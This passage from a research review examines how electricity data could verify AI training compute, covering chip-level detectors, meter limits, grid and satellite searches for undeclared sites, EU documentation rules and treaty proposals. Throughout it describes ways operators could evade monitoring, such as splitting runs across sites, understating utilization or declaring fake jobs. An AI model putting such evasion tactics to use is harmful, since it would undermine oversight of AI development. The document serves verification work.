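| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine signals from the chips' own sensors | 1 | 98.2% accuracy | 3.06% of other work |
| Kimpson | Current to one H200 | 200,000 | Flagged at least 99.9% of training windows | One in 8.8 hours |

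The percentages are not directly comparable, because each study used different workloads and defined success differently. False alarms become harder to manage at scale. If each of 10,000 chips had its own monitor and raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the verifier would receive more than 1,100 an hour. Disguising training can lower detection rates, and it can also use a good deal of the operator's compute.

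### Recognising training is easier than measuring it

None of these detectors estimates how many operations a run has performed. The probe on the H200 could not, even in principle, because it detects only changes in current and misses the steady current that supplies most of the energy. The rhythm of a whole site's power draw is also a poor guide to a run's size, because two runs that each take one step a second can look much the same even if one does twice as much arithmetic per step.

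A trace could still help with the calculation by providing a count of training steps. A run that took one step a second for 29 days would have about 2.5 million steps, and would need 4 × 10^18 operations per step to reach 10^25 FLOP. The verifier could compare the count with the developer's records, but the developer would have to supply the model's size and the amount of data per step.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, examined how much undeclared work a perfect power meter could miss. They assumed that the declared work took place and asked how many more operations could fit within the same energy reading. That number depends on how much the energy per operation can vary.

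Measured energy use on one A100 ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules per operation, a 25-fold difference. Most of this variation came from number precision, but the values being multiplied also mattered. At the same precision, multiplying the most energy-intensive inputs took almost twice as much energy as multiplying zeros. An ordinary declaration would not cover this effect, because it depends on the data passing through the chip.

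If the verifier knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the range narrows to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. Suppose that this work takes up 34% of the A100's peak rate of 312 trillion operations a second. It could then draw anything from 117 to 232 watts, a gap of about 116. The chip's overhead is uncertain by another 41 watts, so the meter cannot rule out 157 watts of undeclared work. Kimpson and colleagues put the lowest cost of an additional 16-bit operation at 0.76 picojoules:

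157 watts ÷ 0.76 picojoules = 206 trillion operations a second

The limit on undeclared work is 66% of the chip's peak rate, which is also all the capacity that the declared work leaves free. If the undeclared work could use 8-bit numbers, the limit would rise to 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity, because the chip can perform 8-bit operations twice as fast.

These limits combine the worst value of every unknown, and a real job might not be able to reach all of them at once. The researchers also constructed a schedule that matched the expected energy but still hid work worth 0.41 of capacity. The most work that can be hidden from a verifier who has only a meter is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16 of capacity. With the most extensive additional checks they considered, including rerunning the declared work, the limit falls to 0.059.

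Even that small fraction matters at a large site. At their peak 16-bit rate, 10,000 A100s could perform 9.8 × 10^25 operations in a year. If the results for one chip apply to all of them, the unexplained compute would be:

| What the verifier has | Largest undeclared share of capacity | Undeclared operations in a year |
|---|---|---|
| A meter, any precision for undeclared work | 1.16 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
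| A meter, undeclared work limited to 16-bit | 0.66 | 6.5 × 10^25 |
| A meter and the most extensive checks | 0.059 | 5.8 × 10^24 |

The amount in the top row exceeds the American threshold, and that in the bottom row exceeds half the EU threshold. This result is much worse than the 17–35% error estimated for a typical conversion, because that estimate assumes nobody is trying to mislead the verifier. The measurements come from a single chip's own sensor, so the exact limits could differ on newer hardware.

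### Looking for sites that nobody has declared

A meter at a declared data centre can't detect training done elsewhere. Developers can split a run among several small sites, each with its own copy of the model, and periodically combine the results. Parshall examined whether electricity grid data could reveal such sites, starting with a group of 16 H100s, the largest that one draft treaty would leave unregistered.

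The servers would draw about 16 kW, and cooling would bring the total to about 26 kW. The average American household uses 1.2 kW, so a site of this size would stand out on a home's meter. It would stand out less among businesses. Parshall estimates that 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kW on average.

Load factor, which is average power divided by peak power, narrows the search. It is typically about 0.5 for a business that closes at night, but close to 1 for chips that train around the clock. Among buildings that average more than 50 kW, only 6 in a measured sample of 796 had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. If that sample were representative, the country would have about 3,700 such buildings, but the estimate from a national computer model of the building stock is fewer than ten. Inspectors could visit all of them in either case.

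Readings every 15 minutes or every hour are enough to calculate a building's average load and load factor, which can help to find suspicious buildings. About 85% of American commercial meters already collect such readings. A trace with several readings a second could then help to show whether a suspicious building is training a model.

### What utilities have already found

Utilities have long looked for hidden loads, mostly to find cannabis growers, cryptocurrency miners and people stealing electricity. Sacramento's municipal utility gave police lists of customers who used more than 3.8 kW on average. A 16-chip site would use about seven times that much. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued over the practice. Parshall notes that American law gives businesses less protection from such searches than it gives homes.

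BC Hydro, the public utility in British Columbia, provides a closer comparison. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 GWh a year from its network. The utility used about 9,000 measuring devices to calculate energy balances for parts of the grid, and searched where the totals did not match. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 illegal sites at the peak, each drawing 20–40 kW, about as much as 16 H100s with their cooling. BC Hydro eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

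But this worked because the growers had bypassed their meters. If an AI developer paid its bills, the utility would find no energy missing. Only the size and pattern of its use could attract attention, and neither would show that the load was AI training. The Sacramento records had the same limitation, since high use only gave the police a reason to look further.

Measurements higher in the grid cover more customers but pick up more unrelated activity. At a campus connection carrying about 1 MW, Parshall found that ordinary loads caused daytime jumps of 30–53 kW, enough to obscure a 26 kW site switching on. At night, the same switch-on was seven to eight times the typical variation.

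Parshall also added the logged training jobs to real recordings from two campuses. A detector found the rhythm of a 16-chip site in almost every hour at some points in the network and almost never at others, depending largely on the wiring. Even a good detector would be hard to use at national scale, because one false alarm a day on each of the roughly 200,000 local distribution lines in the United States would give inspectors about six million a month. These tests are in the paper's appendices, which Parshall says were written by AI, so they deserve more caution than the main analysis.

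### Sites behind a larger customer's meter

Grid data is less useful when the chips share a meter with a much larger customer. Parshall assumes that nobody would notice a site that used less than a fifth of its host's electricity. About 235,000 places in the United States are large enough to hide 16 H100s in this way. The remaining option is to inspect some of them at random, and the number of visits needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden site is about:

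visits = possible hosts × (1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ hidden sites))

Parshall calculates that a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 130 such sites to finish within two years. By the formula, inspectors would then need to make about 5,300 visits, or 2,650 a year. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need only 13 sites, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year. The smaller run is harder to catch because fewer of the possible sites would be hosting part of it. For comparison, the American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

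These numbers assume that an inspector who reaches the right building always recognises the chips, and that the utility's data reveals every site that uses more than a fifth of its host's electricity. Parshall tested a very simple check that flagged lasting increases of 20% in monthly energy, and it missed 17–26% of such sites. Adding those back to the list of possible hosts would roughly double the number of visits. A better check might miss fewer, but nobody has measured one.

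### How small a site can be

Satellites can find large data centres without help from the utility or operator. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) put the smallest size satellites can find at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s. They rely on one open analysis, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it, the largest of which was 3.2 MW. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

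The limit exists because satellite images mainly show the cooling equipment. A 10 MW data centre can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers that would look out of place on an ordinary building of that size. At 1 MW, the cooling equipment looks like a hotel's or hospital's. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive cooling.

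The table shows these limits and the time each site would need to reach the EU threshold at 40% MFU in 16-bit precision.

| H100s | Approximate power | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Visible from a satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 29 days | Usually |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 10 months | Probably not |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 8 years | No |
| 16 | 0.026 MW | 50 years | No |

A developer that can wait most of a year could reach the EU threshold at a single site well below the satellite limit. Reaching the American threshold at that site would take eight years, so a developer that wanted to reach it sooner would need a larger site or many small ones working together.

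Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic than Parshall about finding small sites from electricity records. They note that a steady 10 MW load could also belong to a cryptocurrency mine, a paper mill or a chemical plant. At 0.1 MW, a site would be one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers. Parshall's analysis of load factor suggests that few of those customers use power so steadily, which makes the problem look more manageable. But using load factor this way requires a national authority that can access the meter data and trusts it. A foreign government checking treaty compliance might have neither access nor trust, and would then have to rely much more on satellites and intelligence.

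### Electricity that no utility meter records

If a declared site generates its own power, a verifier can ask for a sealed meter on the generators. An undeclared site that generates its own power may not show up in grid data.

Parshall leaves sites without a grid connection for later work, but does consider factories that generate some of their own power. A run of 10^27 FLOP in two years would need about 20,000 H100s and 32 MW. That load would be less than a fifth of total electricity use at only around fifty industrial sites in the United States, and about half of them run on power they generate themselves. They are mostly refineries, steel mills, chemical works and similar plants.

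A plant of this kind could power the chips only by selling less electricity, making less of its usual product or burning more fuel. American power plants report their generation every month, and the grid operator meters what they export. Production statistics and emissions reports are further checks. An inspector could draw up an energy balance from these records, though most of the figures would come from the company itself.

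A data centre that generates its own power still needs cooling, so satellites could find one above about 10 MW. A smaller one with no grid connection could escape both methods. Inspectors would then have to rely on other evidence, such as chip sales records and whistleblowers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million include about 1.1 million in China, and many belong to smaller companies that investigators could probably identify. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million would still be unaccounted for, 100 times as many as the worked example used.

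## Energy in compute rules, and how an energy threshold would work

EU rules require providers of general-purpose models to document both the compute and the energy used in training, but only the compute figure can trigger further duties. A provider that does not know the energy used may estimate it from the computing resources, whereas a verifier with a meter would estimate compute from energy. An energy figure derived from the computing resources can't serve as an independent check on the compute.

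### How providers estimate their compute

The annex to the European Commission's guidelines describes two methods and leaves the choice to the provider. The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP/s × average utilization

If the number of chips changes during the run, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results.

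The architecture-based method multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. For most language models this comes to about 6 × parameters × tokens. The guidelines treat this formula as reliable if the model has far more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in its input context. This condition is too easy to meet. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on texts of 131,072 tokens exceeds that threshold several million times over, yet comparing tokens with one another would add almost 250% to the count, so a provider using the short formula would report far too little compute. Few developers train mainly on such long texts, however. They made up about 5% of the training of Llama 3.1 405B, for which Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the short formula with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count.

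Providers must document their assumptions, and the estimate should, in their best judgement, be within 30% of the reported figure. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore be acting in good faith even if the true figure is 1.17 × 10^25, above the EU threshold.

Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based method because it is simple and reveals less about a model's design. They also suggest calculating both estimates and taking the harmonic mean, which lies closer to the lower one and so favours the provider near a threshold. If the two methods gave 8 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the ordinary average would be 10^25, but the harmonic mean would be 9.6 × 10^24.

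### Work that uses electricity but doesn't count

For the systemic-risk threshold, the guidelines count compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material written by an AI model). They count every operation equally, whatever its precision. They list several kinds of work that providers can leave out, though all of them use electricity.

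| Work | Counts as training compute | Effect on an estimate from the meter |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning the model | Yes | None beyond the usual conversion error |
| Generating private synthetic data, including rejected samples | Yes | Too high, because writing text takes more energy per operation |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | Too high |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Yes | Too low if it happened elsewhere |
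| Evaluating the model and testing it for dangerous behaviour | No | Too high |
| Exploratory research and failed synthetic-data experiments | No | Too high |
| Training a reward model, or a "teacher" model for this one to imitate | No | Too high |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No | Too high, by up to about a third |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the operations for all 100. Ai2 used about 2,000 MWh to generate synthetic data for Olmo 3, but it would probably not have to count those operations because it publishes its training data. A company that used the same electricity to make the same data would have to count them if it kept the data private.

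Erben and colleagues had advised leaving out the generation of reusable synthetic data altogether, since a developer can train many models on it. But the legislators named synthetic data generation as part of training in their reasoning in the Act, and the Commission followed them.

The exclusions also make the hardware-based method harder to apply. Erben and colleagues point out that a chip's utilization figures cannot separate two processes running at once, so a provider might need separate machines for the work that counts and the work that doesn't. An electricity meter has the same problem on a larger scale, because it may cover a whole room or building.

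### Energy in the technical documentation

Annex XI of the AI Act lists what providers must document about a general-purpose model, including its "known or estimated energy consumption". The *Model Documentation Form*, part of the EU's code of practice for these providers, has fields for energy, compute and related quantities. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises the models, can request more detail than national authorities can.

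| Quantity | What the AI Office can request | What national authorities can request |
|---|---|---|
| Training energy | Megawatt-hours, to two significant figures | The same |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude only |
| Training time | Calendar days, and chip-days for each type of chip | A range, such as 1–3 months |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range |
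| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure |

National authorities can therefore get a more precise figure for energy than for compute. Compute declared as an order of magnitude could lie anywhere in a tenfold range. If an official could estimate compute from energy to within a factor of three either way, the range would be ninefold, and the energy field would be slightly more informative than the compute field.

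The provider can enter "N/A" for energy if a cloud company or chip supplier withholds information it needs, but it must state what is missing. Developers that train on rented computers are the most likely to enter "N/A". The form also has no rule on whether training energy includes cooling, failed runs or early experiments. For Olmo 3, adding the early experiments would have raised the total about fivefold.

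The Commission can set measurement methods in a delegated act. Without one, each provider describes its own method, with a recommended length of 100 words. An official should read that description before using the energy figure, to see whether the provider measured the energy or calculated it from chip-days.

Providers hand over these figures only on request. The request must explain its purpose and cover only what the authority strictly needs, and the authority must keep the answers confidential.

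### Power monitoring in treaty proposals

Proposals for international agreements give electricity a larger role, because countries may not trust one another's paperwork. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. Five include monitoring power consumption to find hidden sites. Four include attaching devices that can measure power or network traffic to the computers at declared sites.

Four of the eight also set limits on training: a "pause button" regime by Al Ramiah and colleagues, a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. None is in kilowatt-hours, so the table converts them at the worked example's rate of 8.1 GWh at the main meter for 10^25 FLOP on H100s.

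| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Electricity | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | 8.1 GWh | None | – |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 0.81 GWh | 10^22 | 0.0081 GWh |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 810 GWh | 10^25 | 8.1 GWh |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 810 GWh | 10^25 | 8.1 GWh |

A run at the lowest limit, 10^22 FLOP, would use about 8,100 kilowatt-hours, less than an average American household uses in a year. No search of electricity totals could find a run that small. The MIRI draft instead relies on registering chips, and covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

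Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. They suggest that operators of declared sites keep a register of what their chips did and show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. They think it is difficult to identify a chip's work from its power use when a well-resourced state is trying to disguise it, but possibly feasible if inspectors get temporary access to the code.

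In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of how meters could support such a register. They warn that a chip's utilization can range from below 1% to around 90%, so a power measurement alone is not enough to determine its rate of computation. They describe three ways around this.

One option is to use meters only to count how many hours the chips were active. The verifier then calculates how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken if the operator ran it efficiently. In the worked example, the operator runs at 40% MFU, and meters would show about 7 million active H100-hours. If the verifier assumed an MFU of 50%, the declared 10^25 FLOP would account for only 5.6 million of them. The remaining fifth would look suspicious, even though the operator had only been less efficient than assumed. Baker and colleagues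 suggest that the verifier could help honest operators reach the assumed efficiency, possibly for a fee, since the operators would save on electricity.

Another approach is to estimate the number of operations from power, using a conversion that accounts for temperature, cooling and the type of work. The same power reading may fit different amounts of different jobs, which an operator could exploit. Suppose one server's reading fits either 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, while a second server's fits 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator could declare the 100-unit option for each server, secretly run both 200-unit options, and do twice the declared work. Baker and colleagues would counter this by rejecting declarations that assign jobs to servers so inefficiently.

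The verifier could also compare how power draw changes over time with the pattern the declared work should produce. An operator might be able to imitate that pattern with fewer chip-hours, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem.

Choosing where to put the meters involves a trade-off between accuracy and ease of installation. A few standard meters can cover a whole data centre, but the verifier must then subtract the energy used by cooling and other equipment, which introduces error. Measuring each chip separately removes most of that error but could require changes inside thousands of servers. In either case, inspectors would have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

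*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 possible mechanisms by how soon governments could use them. Ansari rates power monitoring as ready now for coarse detection, but it needs other signals to distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation. Counters built into the chips would measure operations directly, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Electricity may therefore be useful mainly until a better measure is available.

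### A legal limit in kilowatt-hours

A legislature could replace the compute threshold with an energy threshold, so that the duties apply to any model whose training used more than 81 GWh. The developer and the regulator could read the same meter, and they would not have to agree on how to count operations in an unusual design.

However, such a limit would treat equal amounts of compute unequally. Suppose two companies each train a model with 10^26 FLOP at 40% MFU. One uses H100s in a building with a PUE of 1.5 and needs about 102 GWh. The other uses liquid-cooled GB200s at a PUE of 1.1 and needs about 39 GWh. Only the first would exceed the limit. The second could double its compute and still stay below it, although legislators often most want to cover companies with the newest chips.

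The limit would also drift as chips improve. The table uses Parshall's figures for each server type's rated power, divided by its peak compute in H100s. It assumes the same MFU and PUE for all three.

| Chip | Rated kW per H100 of peak compute | Compute reached at 81 GWh |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.28 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| B200, air-cooled | 0.79 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| GB200, liquid-cooled | 0.66 | 1.9 × 10^26 |

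The real drift could be smaller, because newer chips often achieve a lower MFU. Training at lower precision could make it larger.

Erben and colleagues raise a similar objection to thresholds based on the cost of training. A compute threshold needs adjusting as developers learn to get more capability from each operation. A cost threshold also needs adjusting because operations get cheaper, by a factor of about 1.35 a year. They add that this matters less if the aim is to cover only the most advanced models, since the threshold then has to rise anyway. That defence is weak for an energy limit, because the compute used for notable models has grown four- to five-fold a year, while switching from H100s to GB200s would less than double the compute the limit allows.

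A regulator could publish a separate limit for each type of chip, but it would also need to allow for precision, utilization and cooling, and would in effect be estimating FLOP again. The law would also have to define which electricity to attribute to a model, including whether to count failed runs and generating synthetic data, so an energy limit would replace disputes about counting operations with disputes about allocating kilowatt-hours.

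### Energy as a trigger for inspection

Energy looks more useful if exceeding an energy threshold triggers only an inquiry. A regulator could keep the legal threshold in FLOP and inspect any developer that used enough electricity for a training run above it. Flagging too many developers would take extra time, but it would not impose legal duties on those whose runs fell below the FLOP threshold.

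To set the trigger, the regulator needs a range for operations per joule at the main meter. By Ai2's estimate of site energy, Olmo 3 32B achieved about 2.3 × 10^11, and the worked example assumes 3.4 × 10^11. No comparable logged figures exist for a large run on GB200s, but their rated power implies about 10^12, assuming 50% MFU and a gain of about a quarter from 8-bit arithmetic. A range from 2 × 10^11 to 10^12 is therefore reasonable for now, although 4-bit training might exceed it.

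energy = 10^26 FLOP ÷ operations per joule

This gives 28 GWh for the most efficient run in the range and 139 GWh for the least efficient. To catch every run of 10^26 FLOP, the regulator has to set the trigger at 28 GWh. But the least efficient developer would reach 28 GWh after 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the trigger would also flag some runs at a fifth of the compute threshold. If the most efficient developers improved beyond 10^12 FLOP per joule, the trigger would miss some runs of 10^26 FLOP until the regulator lowered it.

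For the EU threshold, the trigger would be 2.8 GWh, or 10 terajoules. By coincidence, EU law also requires a company to have an energy audit if it uses more than this amount of energy in a year.

Knowing about the hardware and the run narrows the range considerably. The second row below assumes an MFU of 30–50%, and the third applies the 15% error that remained when utilization, power and lost time were well known. Both rows assume a PUE of 1.2.

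| What the regulator knows | Energy for 10^26 FLOP | Smallest run that the trigger could flag |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the hardware | 28–139 GWh | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| H100s, training in 16-bit | 65–108 GWh | 6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| The same, with good logs | 70–95 GWh | 7.4 × 10^25 FLOP |

The 15% is a typical error, not a maximum, so the trigger in the last row would miss a few runs. An inspector can see which chips a site has but relies on the operator for the precision and the logs. A developer that wanted to avoid inspection could claim to train on H100s in 16-bit while using 8-bit, and might then stay below a trigger of 65 GWh. It would be safer to start with the wide range and use the logs only after the trigger has led to an inspection.

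Other uses of electricity on the same meter would cause many more false flags. A site that averages 3.2 MW uses 28 GWh in a year, whatever its computers are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. A mine of that size would reach 28 GWh in about 16 days at full power. A developer's experiments could also cause false flags. If only a fifth of the developer's research electricity went to the final run, as with Olmo 3, it could reach the trigger with a final model trained with about 7 × 10^24 FLOP.

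Developers can also stay below the trigger by dividing a run among sites. On H100s, a run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 81 GWh, so three sites using 27 GWh each would all stay below a trigger of 28 GWh per site. Parshall's calculations suggest that splitting a run usually adds little to the total compute, unless there are many small sites with limited memory and slow connections. Each site must hold a full copy of the model, so small sites limit its size, and the developer must train a smaller model for longer to reach the same performance.

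The regulator could add up a developer's electricity use across all its sites, including rented ones, but it would need to know about every site. Alternatively, it could lower the trigger for each site to a tenth of its level, which would flag any building that averages 0.32 MW or more. A small site behind a factory's meter could still go unnoticed.

A register of large computing clusters would arguably produce much the same list of sites to inspect as an energy threshold, with less effort. But it would show only how much a site could compute, not whether its machines were running, which a meter can show. An energy threshold would be most useful for removing registered but mostly idle sites from the list and for finding large electricity users that nobody had registered. A power trace could then help to distinguish training from other work before anyone visited.

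### Energy as a check on declared compute

In the EU, a regulator could compare energy with declared compute without a new threshold. Erben and colleagues propose that the regulator infer chip-hours from training energy, use them to calculate a third estimate of compute, and compare it with the provider's hardware-based and architecture-based estimates. They consider this highly feasible because the AI Act already lets the Commission request the necessary information. But the energy data would have to be detailed enough to isolate the training run.

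The simplest version compares two fields of the documentation form, training compute and training energy. A range of 2 × 10^11 to 10^12 operations per joule equals 7.2 × 10^20 to 3.6 × 10^21 per megawatt-hour, so a provider that declares 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP should report between about 6,700 and 33,000 MWh. A figure well outside that range would suggest a misplaced decimal point, a missing stage of training, or a different definition of training energy.

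Deliberate understatement is harder to catch. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP on H100s, uses 12.2 GWh, and declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP to stay below the EU threshold. The declared compute and energy work out to 2.05 × 10^11 operations per joule, just inside the wide range. If the regulator knows that the chips are H100s, it can calculate an MFU of 24% from the same figures, which is low enough to justify asking for logs. The developer could still attribute the low MFU to slow networks or a long reinforcement learning stage.

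Chip-days would not reveal a false compute figure, because the developer could truthfully declare about 440,000 H100-days, which is consistent with 12.2 GWh, and lie only about utilization. The check works better against a developer that leaves chips or weeks out of its declaration.

The regulator also has to allow for honest error. The guidelines permit a 30% error in the declared compute, and converting energy to compute can add an error of up to 35%. If the errors are independent, they combine to about 46%, so a smaller gap is weak evidence of non-compliance. Erben and colleagues are even more cautious about the provider's own two estimates, which can honestly differ by a factor of two. They treat only a mismatch of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance.

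Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing figures that all come from the same provider would not detect fraud. Utility bills or interval meter readings would make fraud harder if the regulator could match them to the training site, because the provider would have to account for the electricity actually metered there instead of reporting whatever total suited it.

The most serious objection is the finding by Kimpson and colleagues that a deceptive operator could hide a great deal of work even if the meter were perfect. Their calculation also assumes that the declared work took place, which a meter cannot show. An operator could declare a large harmless job, skip it, and use the electricity for something else.

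Rerunning parts of the declared work addresses both problems, because it can show that the work was real and how much energy it needed. But a rerun needs access to the developer's code and data, and computers that both sides trust. For a domestic regulator that mainly expects mistakes and modest understatement, comparing declarations with utility records would be much cheaper and could identify the few that justify a rerun.
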